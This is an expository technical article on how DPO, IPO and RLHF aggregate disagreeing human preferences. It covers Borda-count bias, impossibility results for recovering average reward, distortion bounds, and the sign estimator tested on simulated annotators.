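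In the pooled choices, y2 beats y1 50.2% of the time, y1 beats y3 57.5% of the time, and y2 beats y3 52.0% of the time. If y3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two make up 49% each, the Borda counts are 0.5005 for y1 and 0.5014 for y2, so DPO ranks y2 first. If y3's share rises to 4%, the counts become 0.5020 and 0.5018, and DPO ranks y1 first. A larger share of y3 helps y1 because y1 beats y3 more often than y2 does. The average rewards do not change, and the reversal occurs even with unlimited data.

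The two responses are nearly tied at both sampling rates, so this reversal alone would barely affect a policy. If developers sample all three responses equally, y1 leads by 0.524 to 0.507. The fitted margin then favours y1 by about 0.07, although the average margin favours y2 by 0.5. Shirali and colleagues get a larger effect by setting y3's reward to 2 for both types, so that y3 is nobody's favourite. In that case, y2 has a tiny lead when y3 is absent from the data, but y1 leads by 0.62 to 0.55 when all three responses are equally common.

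The amount of noise in people's choices also affects the ranking. If everyone in the original example chose with probability σ(margin/2), y2 would return to first place under equal sampling. Halving the margins puts more of them on the nearly straight part of σ, where Borda count stays closer to average reward.

Siththaranjan and colleagues use results from social choice theory to point out that annotators can influence the fit by misreporting their preferences, because the fit depends on win rates. With equal sampling in the original example, type B's favourite, y2, comes second. Type B honestly chooses y3 over y1 73% of the time. If type B chose y3 90% of the time instead, y1's Borda count would fall to 0.496 and y2 would come first with 0.507.

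Sampling cannot reverse the ranking when pooled preferences are strongly transitive. This means the responses can be ordered so that, whenever i comes before j and j before k, the majority for i over k is at least as large as both the majority for i over j and the majority for j over k. A response higher in the order then does at least as well against every alternative as one lower down, so under any D its Borda count is at least as high. Chen and colleagues prove this for IPO, and the ranking result also holds for DPO because it too ranks responses by Borda count.

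A mixture of Bradley–Terry models may not be strongly transitive, even though each model in it is. In the example with three responses, the majority order is y2, y1, y3. Strong transitivity fails because only 52.0% prefer y2 to y3, while 57.5% prefer y1 to y3.

When it fails, the ranking can change substantially. In a simple version of a construction by Chen and colleagues, 55% of people prefer y1 to each of y2, y3 and y4, while 95% prefer y2 to both y3 and y4, and 95% prefer y3 to y4. If almost every sampled response is y4, the Borda counts of y2 and y3 are about 0.95 and that of y1 is about 0.55, so y1 ranks third even though a majority prefers it to each of the others.

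Chen and colleagues also show that developers can prevent this by sampling the majority winner most of the time. The majority winner has a win rate of one half against itself, and every other response wins less than half of its comparisons with it. Chen and colleagues consider such sampling plausible because trained models tend to produce good responses more often than poor ones. However, this ranks the majority winner first, and that response need not have the highest average reward. The running example has only one pair to compare, so no change in sampling would make y1 win.

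Sampling can also change the size of the fitted margins without changing the ranking. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's solution is the same for every D only if the pooled choices fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Suppose developers sample almost only yi and yj. The fit must then reproduce the choice rate for that pair, so σ(s(yi) − s(yj)) = P(yi ≻ yj). If the scores never change with D, this equation must hold for every pair, so the choices must follow a Bradley–Terry model. Mixtures generally don't, so DPO's policy for a mixed population usually depends on how the data were collected.

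IPO's margins depend on sampling even when everyone shares one reward function. Suppose two good responses differ in reward by 1 and both always beat all the others. Comparisons with the other responses do not distinguish the two good ones, so IPO's margin between them is 0.231 times the share of sampled responses that are good. The margin is 0.046 if that share is 20% and 0.185 if it is 80%. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that, for IPO, sampling preferred responses more often widens the gaps between them. For DPO, they prove a weaker result about weighted averages of the gaps under small changes in sampling.

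These effects can build up when developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the current policy's own responses. Chen and colleagues simulate this for IPO and DPO, using preference tables derived from ratings in HelpSteer, a public dataset of scored model responses. The policy can keep oscillating between responses if the preferences contain a cycle, and it can end up almost always giving one response if they are strongly transitive. Both problems get worse if each round relies heavily on the current policy for sampling or as the reference. The simulations treat the preference probabilities as known and don't involve training a language model.

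### Why compromise responses can win

The Borda ranking can favour a response that nobody wants very much. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with three equally common types of people who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
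| Borda count, equal sampling | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |

Types A and C each get 1 more reward from a medium summary than from a short one, and choose the medium one 73% of the time. Type B gets 3 less and chooses it 5% of the time. Overall, the medium summary gets 50.3% of the choices, although it gives people less reward on average. The same is true against long summaries, with types A and B swapped. The medium summary therefore beats both alternatives, and no change in sampling would remove its lead.

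The reversal in rank is small, but the fit also loses most of the information about how much people care. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, the average-reward policy produces medium summaries 26% of the time and each of the others 37%. DPO produces medium summaries 34% of the time and each of the others 33%. With β = 0.1 the gap is much larger, and the average-reward policy produces medium summaries 2% of the time while DPO produces them 36%. This is an error if the target is average reward, though some designers may welcome the compromise.

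### How the fit discounts firm preferences

The Borda result describes how the loss treats responses. Aouad and colleagues describe the same bias in terms of how much influence each person has. They assume that rewards are linear, so each response has a vector of features, each person has a vector of tastes b, and the reward is the dot product of the two. Let X be the difference in features between two responses, and let b̂ be the single taste vector that minimises the logistic loss on pooled choices. Setting the slope to zero gives

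E[σ(X·b̂)X] = E[σ(X·b)X],

where the right-hand side averages over people as well as pairs.

Suppose X has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables, then says that for any fixed b, E[σ(X·b)X] = C b E[σ′(X·b)], where σ′ is the slope of σ. Applying it to both sides and cancelling C leaves

b̂ ∝ E[w(b)b], with w(b) = E[σ′(X·b)].

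The expectation in w(b) is over pairs of responses. The logistic loss weights each person by w(b), whereas the average-reward target, E[b], weights everyone equally.

The slope σ′(t) equals σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), which is also the variance of a single choice at margin t. It is 0.25 for someone with no preference, 0.149 at a margin of 1.5 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A person's weight is therefore the average variance of their choices, which is highest for people who choose almost at random and falls as preferences get firmer.

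This reverses the result in a one-feature version of the running example. Suppose X is standard normal and the three types have tastes of 1.5, 1.5 and −4, with weights of 0.177, 0.177 and 0.091. Each member of the third type then counts about half as much as anyone else. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.177 × 1.5 − 0.091 × 4 = +0.17. The fitted taste is about +0.22, whereas the average taste is −1/3.

Under Aouad and colleagues' Gaussian assumption, the weight falls roughly in inverse proportion to the strength of a person's tastes, so the product w(b)b levels off and does not fall to zero. Their conclusion that, in the limit, the people who care most have no effect on the fit is therefore too strong. The third type contributes −0.365 to the sum when its taste is −4 and −0.399 when its taste is −40. It still affects the fit, but its contribution can never outweigh the +0.53 from the other two types.

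The formula for the weights is exact only for linear rewards and Gaussian feature differences, and the features of real responses may not be Gaussian. The reason for the weighting applies more generally. A person can add at most one choice to each comparison, however much they care about the outcome.

### How often the rankings change in survey data

To see how much sampling matters with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They left out questions with fewer than three options and grouped respondents into user types by political leaning (Republican, Democratic or neither). Within each group, they defined an option's reward as the logarithm of the share of people who chose it, up to a constant. They used these rewards to calculate how often each option would win a pairwise comparison, then searched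 for the smallest departure from equal sampling that would change the Borda ranking.

Changing the sampling distribution could change the ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top choice for 136 (9%). In half of the cases where the ranking could change, moving less than 0.23 of the probability from some options to others (the total-variation distance) was enough. With four options that each start at 25%, a distance of 0.23 could mean raising one option to 48% and lowering the others by a total of 23 percentage points.

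For one question, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although each group ranks it second or third. The option with the highest average reward is "not at all likely", which Republicans rank first and people with no leaning rank second. Shifting the sampling by 0.2 changes the Borda winner.

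Shirali and colleagues chose this question to illustrate the problem, and it isn't typical. They report that Borda count and average reward give the same ranking for most questions, possibly because the political groups often gave similar answers. The figure of 306 also comes from a search for any distribution that would change the ranking, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary data collection would change it. But three political groups are a coarse division of the population, and the analysis treats all disagreement within a group as noise. Finer groups could reveal larger differences in reward, and so more questions on which the two rankings differ.

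## Can any loss recover the average-reward policy from anonymous comparisons?

No loss can recover the average-reward policy for every population, because populations with different average-reward policies can make the same choices. The population in the running example and a uniform population in which everyone has a margin of +0.205 are two such populations.

| | Three types | Uniform population |
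|---|---|---|
| Margins | +1.5, +1.5, −4 | +0.205 for everyone |
| Share of choices favouring y2 | 0.551 | 0.551 |
| Average margin | −0.333 | +0.205 |
| Optimal probability of y2 (β = 1) | 0.417 | 0.551 |

If each person labels one pair, either population produces independent choices, each with a 55.1% chance of favouring y2. The datasets therefore have the same distribution at every size, so no training procedure can distinguish the two populations. It will favour the same response in both cases, although the optimal policies favour different ones. DPO gives the correct result for the uniform population but not for the mixed one. A loss that gave h = −1/3 on these data would give the wrong result for the uniform population. Fitting a separate reward model doesn't help, since it uses the same choices.

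Knowing that there are three equally common types also doesn't help. If the third type's margin is −40 and the other two have margins of 1.56, the share is still 55.1% and the average margin is −12.3. If the third type's margin is +40 and the others have −0.72, the share is again 55.1%, but the average is +12.9. Any average margin is possible with the same share. A developer could use prior beliefs to choose between these populations, but more comparisons of this kind would never test those beliefs.

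Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises whenever the function from margins to choice probabilities is not linear. If it were linear, the pooled share would determine the average margin. Gölz and colleagues mention a 2011 voting model by Caragiannis and Procaccia that has this property. Each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it, so an option's vote count is an unbiased estimate of its total utility.

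### The general impossibility theorem

Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking by average reward is not learnable from anonymous comparisons if there are at least two responses and two user types. This holds even under a weak definition of "learnable", which only requires an algorithm to return the correct ranking with probability some fixed amount ε better than guessing, for every population. With two responses, being right 50.1% of the time would be enough. The dataset can be any finite size, and that size may depend on ε and on the average rewards, but not on how individual rewards vary around those averages.

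The proof makes a population's preferences hard to detect by mixing in people who have none. It multiplies everyone's rewards by a number γ greater than 1, shrinks this group to a fraction 1/γ of the population, and makes everyone else indifferent between all responses. The average reward stays the same because the larger rewards offset the smaller size of the group. In the running example, this gives the following populations.

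| γ | People with opinions | Their margins | Average margin | Share of choices favouring y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.5, 1.5, −4 | −1/3 | 0.5510 |
| 10 | 10% | 15, 15, −40 | −1/3 | 0.5167 |
| 100 | 1% | 150, 150, −400 | −1/3 | 0.5017 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,500, 1,500, −4,000 | −1/3 | 0.5002 |

Now fix the number of comparisons at n. The chance that at least one of them comes from a person with an opinion is at most n/γ, which falls to zero as γ grows, so the dataset becomes indistinguishable from n tosses of a fair coin. The average margin is still −1/3, so the algorithm must still put y1 first with probability at least 1/2 + ε, and must therefore do the same on coin tosses. Reversing every margin also produces data that approaches coin tosses, but then the algorithm must put y2 first with probability at least 1/2 + ε. These probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.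 The same contradiction arises with m responses, because each of the m! rankings would need a probability of at least 1/m! + ε on the same coin tosses.

This argument assumes nothing about σ except that indifferent people choose at random, so the theorem covers other continuous models of choice as well as Bradley–Terry. The argument also requires rewards to have no upper limit, because γ has to grow indefinitely. With bounded rewards and a linear choice model, the average would be recoverable.

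The impossibility holds even if the size of the dataset can depend on γ. Enough comparisons would then distinguish the data from coin tosses. At γ = 100, about 240,000 would identify the majority's favourite 95% of the time. But the two populations at the start of this section produce identical datasets at any size, which proves the impossibility for two responses under the Bradley–Terry model.

In another proof, Shirali and colleagues show the same for more responses. In a version with three responses, the population has three equal groups, each with a different favourite. Each group chooses its favourite over either of the other two responses two thirds of the time, and is indifferent between those two. Every pair therefore splits exactly 50–50 in the whole population. In the groups that favour y2 and y3, everyone's reward for the favourite is log 2 = 0.69 above the rest. In the group that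 favours y1, half the members choose it 96.7% of the time and the other half only 36.7% of the time. These rates still average two thirds, but the group's average reward for y1 is 1.41. Across all three groups, y1 has an average reward of 0.47, compared with 0.23 for each of the others. Even an infinite dataset would not reveal this advantage, because relabelling the responses could give y2 or y3 the highest average reward without changing the data.

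Shirali and colleagues give another proof based on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which concerns the limits of voting rules. An algorithm that ranks each pair using only the comparisons of that pair behaves like a voting rule that ignores irrelevant alternatives. Friedgut, Kalai and Naor proved that such a rule, applied to nearly random votes, must either produce cycles fairly often or almost copy a single voter, whereas ranking by average reward does neither.

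Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this result in 2023 for two responses and two types of people who always choose the response with the higher reward. These people's choices show how many of them prefer each response, but not how strongly. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended the result to the Bradley–Terry model in 2025, and Shirali and colleagues then generalised it to any continuous model. Because of the theorem, a developer has to assume more about the population (for example, that tastes are symmetric around their average), collect information about annotators, or accept an approximation.

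### Why the variance of margins can't be estimated

A less ambitious approach is to keep the ordinary loss and correct it for disagreement. The pooled share depends on both the average margin and how widely the margins vary, so an estimate of their variance would allow a rough correction. Shirali and colleagues prove that M-estimators can't get this estimate from anonymous comparisons either. Most practical learning methods, including DPO, are M-estimators, meaning they choose the value that minimises a sum of losses over the data points.

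Let V be a candidate for the variance on one pair, and let ρ₂(V) and ρ₁(V) be the losses it incurs when an annotator chooses y2 or y1. Because V is the same for all annotators, averaging over types gives an expected loss of

p ρ₂(V) + (1 − p) ρ₁(V),

where p is the pooled share that favours y2. The types' margins affect this expression only through p. Whatever functions ρ₁ and ρ₂ a developer chooses, populations with the same p lead to the same estimate.

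The variance of the margins is 6.72 in the running example and zero in the uniform population, but p is 0.551 in both. When each person labels only once, the result holds for every estimator, not just M-estimators, because no estimator can distinguish two populations that generate identical data.

### How much average utility can a method guarantee?

If no method can always find the best policy, it makes sense to ask how far below the best it might fall. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion, a concept from social choice theory. They give each person utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a margin equals k times the difference in utility, so k is the largest margin anyone can have. Write U(π) for the average utility of policy π across people. The distortion of a method is the largest possible value of

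[highest U(π) among policies with KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ τ] / U(the method's policy),

over all populations, reference policies and limits τ, when the number of comparisons grows without bound. The method's own policy has to respect the same limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always achieves the highest possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half of it.

Suppose that k = 4 in the running example, and that the third type has utilities of 1 for y1 and 0 for y2, while the other two types have 0 for y1 and 0.375 for y2. The average utility is 0.333 for y1 and 0.25 for y2, so a method that always produces y2 falls short by a factor of 1.33. Always producing y1 risks a worse result, because the data would look the same if everyone had a utility of 0 for y1 and 0.051 for y2. Following the majority therefore has lower distortion here, even though y1 has the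 higher average utility in the three-type population.

Ratios also depend on where the utility scale has its zero, which comparisons can't determine. If the first two types had utilities of 0.625 and 1 instead of 0 and 0.375, their choices would be the same, but the factor would be 1.125 instead of 1.33. The ranking by average reward would not change, but a distortion bound limits a ratio, so it is best read as a rough guide to how much a method can lose.

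Gölz and colleagues' bounds use the quantity

D = (k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)),

which is 1.08 at k = 1, 2.07 at k = 4 and 5.00 at k = 10. They compare Nash learning, which looks for an equilibrium between two policies, with DPO and with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model with the logistic loss and then trains a policy on it.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
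|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D², and at least about k when k is large | Can grow exponentially with k |

They suggest choosing k based on how often people pick the worst possible response over the best one. If this happens 1% of the time, then k = log 99 ≈ 4.6 and D is 2.34. Nash learning would then achieve at least 43% of the highest possible average utility, so the loss could be considerable in the worst case.

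The lower bound for every method comes from another population whose choices look random. In this example, k = 4 and the list of responses is long. About 2.03% of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for the others. The few strong preferences exactly balance the many weak ones, so every pair splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.0203, compared with 0.0098 for each of the others, a ratio of 2.07. Because the comparisons don't reveal which response is special, any method will almost always pick one of the others when the list is long.

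With two or more comparisons per person, a method might identify the special response from patterns in each person's answers. Gölz and colleagues extend the bound to this setting for methods that rarely choose a response that loses to every other response in a majority vote. Borda count and Nash learning meet that condition.

The proof that Nash learning achieves D is short. Let L = 1/4 be the slope of σ at zero, and let ℓ = (σ(k) − 1/2)/k be the slope of the straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at k. For margins t between 0 and k, σ(t) − 1/2 lies between ℓt and Lt. It follows that, for any person with utilities u(x) and u(y) between 0 and 1,

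σ(k[u(x) − u(y)]) − 1/2 ≤ k[L u(x) − ℓ u(y)].

Averaging over people and over the responses of two policies replaces u(x) and u(y) with the policies' average utilities. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any policy inside the KL limit, including the best one, π*, so the left-hand side is at least zero when x comes from the Nash policy and y from π*. This gives U(π*)/U(Nash) ≤ L/ℓ, which is D.

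The proof for RLHF without a KL limit produces D² because it uses the same inequality twice, once to compare the Borda winner with a typical sampled response and once to bring in the best response.

Training usually subtracts a KL penalty instead of limiting the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy trained with a penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to its own distance from the reference. Nash learning's guarantee therefore still holds, but only relative to policies at least as close to the reference as the trained policy. With a very strong penalty, this guarantee is weak, because even the unchanged reference policy would meet it as the only policy at distance zero.

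### Why a KL limit can make RLHF much worse

RLHF can do far worse with a KL limit because the limit may force it to choose between responses it has ranked badly. Here is a numerical version of Gölz and colleagues' construction with k = 10.

| | Response a | Response b | Response c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 99.982% of people | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 0.018% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.10 | 0.00018 | 0.9998 |
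| Share of wins against c | 0.0214% | 0.0227% | – |

Suppose c appears in the data 50,000 times as often as a or b. The learned rewards of a and b then depend almost entirely on how often each beats c, and b beats c slightly more often than a does. Without a KL limit this would not matter, since c has the highest reward and is also the best response. But suppose the reference policy splits nearly all its probability between a and b, and the KL limit is log 2. A policy can then put nearly all its probability on either a or b, but can barely raise the probability of c. RLHF selects b, although a would give people about 550 times as much utility on average.

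The factor of 550 appears only when the reference policy's probability of producing c is far below one in a million. At one in a million, the policy with the highest learned reward within the limit would give c a probability of about 7% and a and b nearly equal probabilities. Its average utility would be 0.114, compared with 0.128 for the best policy allowed. The theorem shows that RLHF has no good general guarantee, but the example behind it is far from ordinary training.

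All these bounds for RLHF assume that developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if some responses are more likely to appear together, RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large for any k, whereas Nash learning's remains D. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a single Bradley–Terry model to users' votes between two anonymous language models. The leaderboard oversamples new and highly ranked models, so its pairs are not independent, and there is no general limit on how much more useful another model could be than the top-ranked one. This is a worst-case result, and they do not estimate the leaderboard's actual error.

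### When the training data match the reference policy

In the example above, c is common in the data and almost absent from the reference policy. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that exponential distortion comes from this mismatch and not from RLHF itself. Haghtalab, who worked on the original paper, also co-wrote this reply.

They change two assumptions. They clip the learned rewards to a fixed range, and they limit the mismatch between the data and the reference policy. For each response, the logarithm of the ratio between its probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy can be at most B, so B = 3 allows a ratio of about 20. For a representative range of penalty strengths, they prove that RLHF's worst-case distortion is proportional to kB, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Under this bound, distortion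 can grow exponentially with k only if B does too, even though B is the logarithm of a ratio. In the one-in-a-million version of the example, B is only about 14.

If the data and the reference policy match exactly, the distortion is at most a constant times k. No method can do better than about k/2 when k is large, so RLHF is optimal up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. Matching is a natural assumption if developers collect comparisons between the reference policy's own responses, but less so if they reuse a public dataset of responses from other models. When the data and the reference policy differ, the loss is relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, according to the summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*.

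This reply makes RLHF look much safer for average utility, but it doesn't make the logistic loss consistent. In the running example, RLHF still gives y2 the higher reward even if the data and the reference policy match perfectly, with both uniform over y1 and y2.

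## When is it enough to learn which response most people prefer?

Pooled comparisons establish which response in a pair most people prefer. Aouad and colleagues show that this is enough to rank responses by average reward if people differ symmetrically, meaning that margins a given distance above the average are as common as margins the same distance below it. They use this result to justify a different loss, the sign estimator.

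### Why symmetry makes the majority right

Write a person's margin on a pair as m + d, where m is the average margin and d is that person's deviation from it. The share of people who choose y2 is

g(m) = E[σ(m + d)],

where the expectation runs over people. Suppose d and −d have the same distribution. If m = 0, people with deviation d choose y2 with probability σ(d), and the equally common people with deviation −d do so with probability σ(−d). These two probabilities add up to 1, so g(0) = 1/2. Since σ is increasing, g is too, and the majority favours y2 exactly when m is positive.

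For example, suppose half of a population has a margin of 2.67 and the other half has a margin of −3.33. The average margin is −1/3, as in the running example, and 48.5% of choices favour y2, so the majority correctly favours y1. The log-odds of that share are only −0.06, so the choices show the sign of the average margin but not its size.

The proof needs symmetry in d, which is the difference between a person's deviations on the two responses. Aouad and colleagues state their assumption for each response separately, and that isn't sufficient. The running example can satisfy it:

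| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from average reward of y1 | −1.83 | 0 | +1.83 |
| Deviation from average reward of y2 | 0 | +1.83 | −1.83 |
| Difference (d) | +1.83 | +1.83 | −3.67 |
| Margin (d − 0.33) | +1.5 | +1.5 | −4 |

The deviations on each response are symmetric around zero, but their differences are not, and 55.1% of choices favour y2. The theorem holds if people's deviations are jointly symmetric, meaning that reversing all of a person's deviations at once gives an equally common kind of person. Normally distributed tastes, which economists often assume, meet this stronger condition.

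In the running example, the sign estimator ranks y2 first, even though y2 has the lower average reward. With deviations of +1.83, +1.83 and −3.67, the majority picks the wrong response only when the two are close, with an average margin between −0.77 and 0. But the condition fails in the kind of population that causes most concern, where a minority objects strongly and no group of similar size is equally enthusiastic. Anonymous comparisons can't show whether a population is symmetric, because a skewed population and a uniform one can produce the same data.

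### Counting disagreements

Most datasets have too few labels per pair for a developer to reliably find the majority preference by counting votes. The developer therefore needs a reward model that generalises across pairs. The sign estimator picks the reward model whose ranking agrees with as many individual choices as possible, which means minimising the 0–1 ranking loss instead of the logistic loss.

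If a share p of people prefer y2 to y1, ranking y2 first contradicts a share 1 − p of choices, and ranking y1 first contradicts a share p. Ranking the less popular response first therefore raises the expected loss on that pair by |2p − 1|. Under symmetry, the average reward ranks the majority's choice first on every pair, so no reward function has a lower expected loss. Any other reward function that minimises the loss must order almost every pair the same way, provided ties in average reward are negligible. The sign estimator is therefore ordinally consistent for average reward, as long as the model can represent the average reward's ranking.

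This objective is the same as Kemeny's rule when the data cover all pairs equally often. Aouad and colleagues give a condition under which Kemeny's ranking matches the ranking by average reward.

On a single pair, the logistic loss also follows the majority. The two losses differ when one set of scores has to fit many pairs. Aouad and colleagues give an example with two features and two equally common types, whose taste vectors are (2, −1) and (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), and tastes are symmetric around it. If the feature differences between responses are standard normal, the weighting formula for the logistic loss gives the first type, which has firmer tastes, a weight of 0.141 and the second a weight of 0.207. The fitted vector is proportional to (0.282, 0.065), which points 13° away from the average and puts 7% of pairs in the wrong order. With unlimited data, the sign estimator recovers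 (1, 0) exactly.

The logistic loss finds the right direction under a stronger form of symmetry. Each person's deviation from the average taste vector has a part along that vector and a part at right angles to it. When feature differences are standard normal, it is enough for the second part to be distributed symmetrically whatever the value of the first. This condition fails in the example above because the first part completely determines the second.

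### How many comparisons the estimate needs

With linear rewards, the 0–1 loss depends only on the direction of the fitted taste vector, so no amount of data can determine its length. Aouad and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the direction of the average taste vector if tastes are symmetric around their average and the feature differences have a density that stays above some positive value near the origin. Without the second condition, several directions could rank every observed pair the same way.

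The error bound for a finite dataset also requires the feature differences and their density to be bounded. Finally, in every direction, some fixed share of people must deviate from the average vector by less than about 0.35 times its length. The angle between the estimated and true vectors then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons.

The cube root comes from balancing the rise in expected loss against the sampling error. If the estimate is off by a small angle α, the share of pairs it misorders is proportional to α. Those pairs are also nearly tied, with majorities proportional to α, so the expected loss rises only by about α². Only about nα of the n comparisons distinguish the estimate from the truth, so the sampling error in the average loss is about √(α/n). Setting α² equal to √(α/n) gives α = n^(−1/3). Halving the error therefore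 takes eight times as many comparisons, rather than the four times needed when the error falls as n^(−1/2).

A population of two opposed groups can be symmetric and still fail the last condition, because nobody is close to the average. In the example with tastes of (2, −1) and (0, 1), everyone is 1.41 away from the average vector, whose length is 1. The sign estimator is still consistent there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its rate.

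Economists have studied this estimator since 1975, when Charles Manski introduced it as the maximum score method. In *Honest Inference for Stochastic Optimization* (2025), Manski's criterion selects the unit vector θ that maximises the sum of label × sign(θ·X), where labels are +1 or −1 and X is the difference in features. This is the linear sign estimator. Manski requires the random part of each choice to have a median of zero for every value of X. In a mixed population, the random part combines a person's deviation with the noise in their choice. Symmetry is sufficient for a zero median but not necessary. Kim and Pollard derived the cube-root rate in 1990, and Aouad and colleagues add a bound for finite datasets and the link to average reward. By comparison, methods that estimate the full distribution of tastes have error rates that get much worse as the number of features grows.

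Their theorem assumes independent comparisons, but in practice one annotator may label many pairs, and the same prompt may go to many annotators. *Maximum score and non-smooth M-estimators with multiway dependence* (2026) proves that the estimator remains consistent with these overlapping groups, under suitable conditions, but that its limiting distribution depends on how strongly the groups influence the labels.

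### What the ranking leaves undetermined

The optimal policy depends on the size of the rewards relative to β, not only on their order. If the learned reward is c times the average reward, with c unknown, the resulting policy is optimal for a penalty of β/c instead of β. In a symmetric population with an average margin of −1/3, a learned margin of −1 would give y2 a probability of 0.269 at β = 1, whereas the average-reward policy gives it 0.417. Raising β to 3 would correct this, but the sign estimator provides no way to find that value.

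For linear rewards, this is a fairly mild limitation. Aouad and colleagues point out that varying β produces the same set of policies for every c, and developers often tune β anyway. A developer who limits the policy's KL divergence from the reference, instead of subtracting a penalty, doesn't need to know c, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policy within the limit is best.

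For more general rewards, knowing the ranking may not be enough. Suppose three responses have average rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the learned rewards are 0, 1 and 10. The ranking is correct, but no choice of β makes the policy based on the learned rewards equal to the one based on the average rewards. With a uniform reference policy, the average-reward policy gives the same odds for the third response over the second as for the second over the first. The learned rewards make the odds for the third over the second much larger. Aouad and colleagues show that the two policies still rank the responses the same way if the reference policy already ranks them by average reward.

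### A test with simulated annotators

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on "digital twins", which Toubia and colleagues created in 2025. Each twin is a language-model persona based on one person's answers to about 500 survey questions. Given some of a person's answers, language models predicted the others with about 88% accuracy.

The experiment used 200 of these personas, half chosen to represent clusters of similar people and half at random. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a persona's survey summary and asked which response would be more helpful. They used the model's probability for each option to fit a taste vector with 2,880 features for each persona. The average of the 200 vectors served as the true average. They then simulated individual choices from the vectors and compared the logistic loss with the sign estimator.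 They repeated the test after multiplying the variance of tastes to see the effect of larger differences between people.

| Variance of tastes | Angular error, logistic | Angular error, sign | Misordered pairs, logistic | Misordered pairs, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.2° | 41.6° | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| × 4 | 65.9° | 43.4° | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| × 8 | 70.9° | 47.1° | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| × 12 | 74.4° | 49.7° | 18.2% | 11.2% |

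The fall from 11.6% to 8.2% is a 29% reduction, although Aouad and colleagues describe it as about 40% in their discussion. They also give the training size as 200,000 comparisons, but their described set-up of 4,000 simulated users who each label five pairs would produce 20,000.

The sign estimator did better at every level of variance, even though the personas' tastes were not exactly symmetric. An error of 42° is still large, and would misorder 23% of pairs if feature differences were spread evenly in all directions. The actual figure was 8%, which suggests that most pairs differ mainly along directions where the estimate is accurate.

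It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from handling differences between people. Quadrupling the variance of tastes raised the logistic loss's angular error by less than 3°, so much of the original 63° may have another cause. One possibility is ordinary sampling error, which could be considerable with 2,880 features. The two methods also used different training settings, including a learning rate 100 times higher for the sign estimator. A control in which all personas shared one taste vector would help separate these explanations. The personas may also differ less than real people, since one language model produced all their preferences. On a typical pair, two random personas' choice probabilities differed by only about ten percentage points.

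The researchers also tried a method that tracks individuals, using expectation–maximisation to sort users into segments, fitting a reward to each segment and averaging the results. With two segments, it did better than the logistic loss but worse than the sign estimator. Its performance declined with three or five segments. Each user gave only five labels, which are very few for identifying a user's segment, so this is a weak test of what such methods could do with more data.

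### Why a convex loss may not follow the majority

Finding the exact minimum of the 0–1 loss is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every dataset. The usual remedy is to replace it with a convex surrogate, whose minimum is much easier to find. In 2006, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe described when this is safe. If a surrogate charges Φ(h) for a choice of y2 and Φ(−h) for a choice of y1, its expected value on a pair is

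pΦ(h) + (1 − p)Φ(−h).

The surrogate is classification-calibrated if the h that minimises this expression always has the majority's sign. The logistic loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − h), both qualify. If a model could set h separately for each pair, minimising either loss would recover each pair's majority preference.

A reward model can't do this, because it derives all its margins from one set of scores. In the example with tastes of (2, −1) and (0, 1), consider a pair with a feature difference of (0.2, −1). The average margin is 0.2 and 53.6% of choices favour y2, but the logistic fit ranks y1 first. A linear reward with weights (1, 0) ranks every pair correctly here, but calibration also requires the model to represent the log-odds of the pooled choices, which are not linear in the features. Replacing the 0–1 loss with a logistic surrogate would therefore bring back the ordinary reward-model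 loss and its bias.

Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, studied the harder problem of making as few errors as possible when the available models may be unable to follow every majority. They prove that hinge losses are the only surrogates that always achieve this when the only restriction is on which classifications are possible. This is because the hinge loss on a choice of y2 is the straight line 1 − h for values of h between −1 and 1, and equals twice the 0–1 loss at the two ends. But a linear reward can't give every pair a value of exactly +1 or −1, and when the model's form is also restricted in this way, even the hinge loss can be inconsistent.

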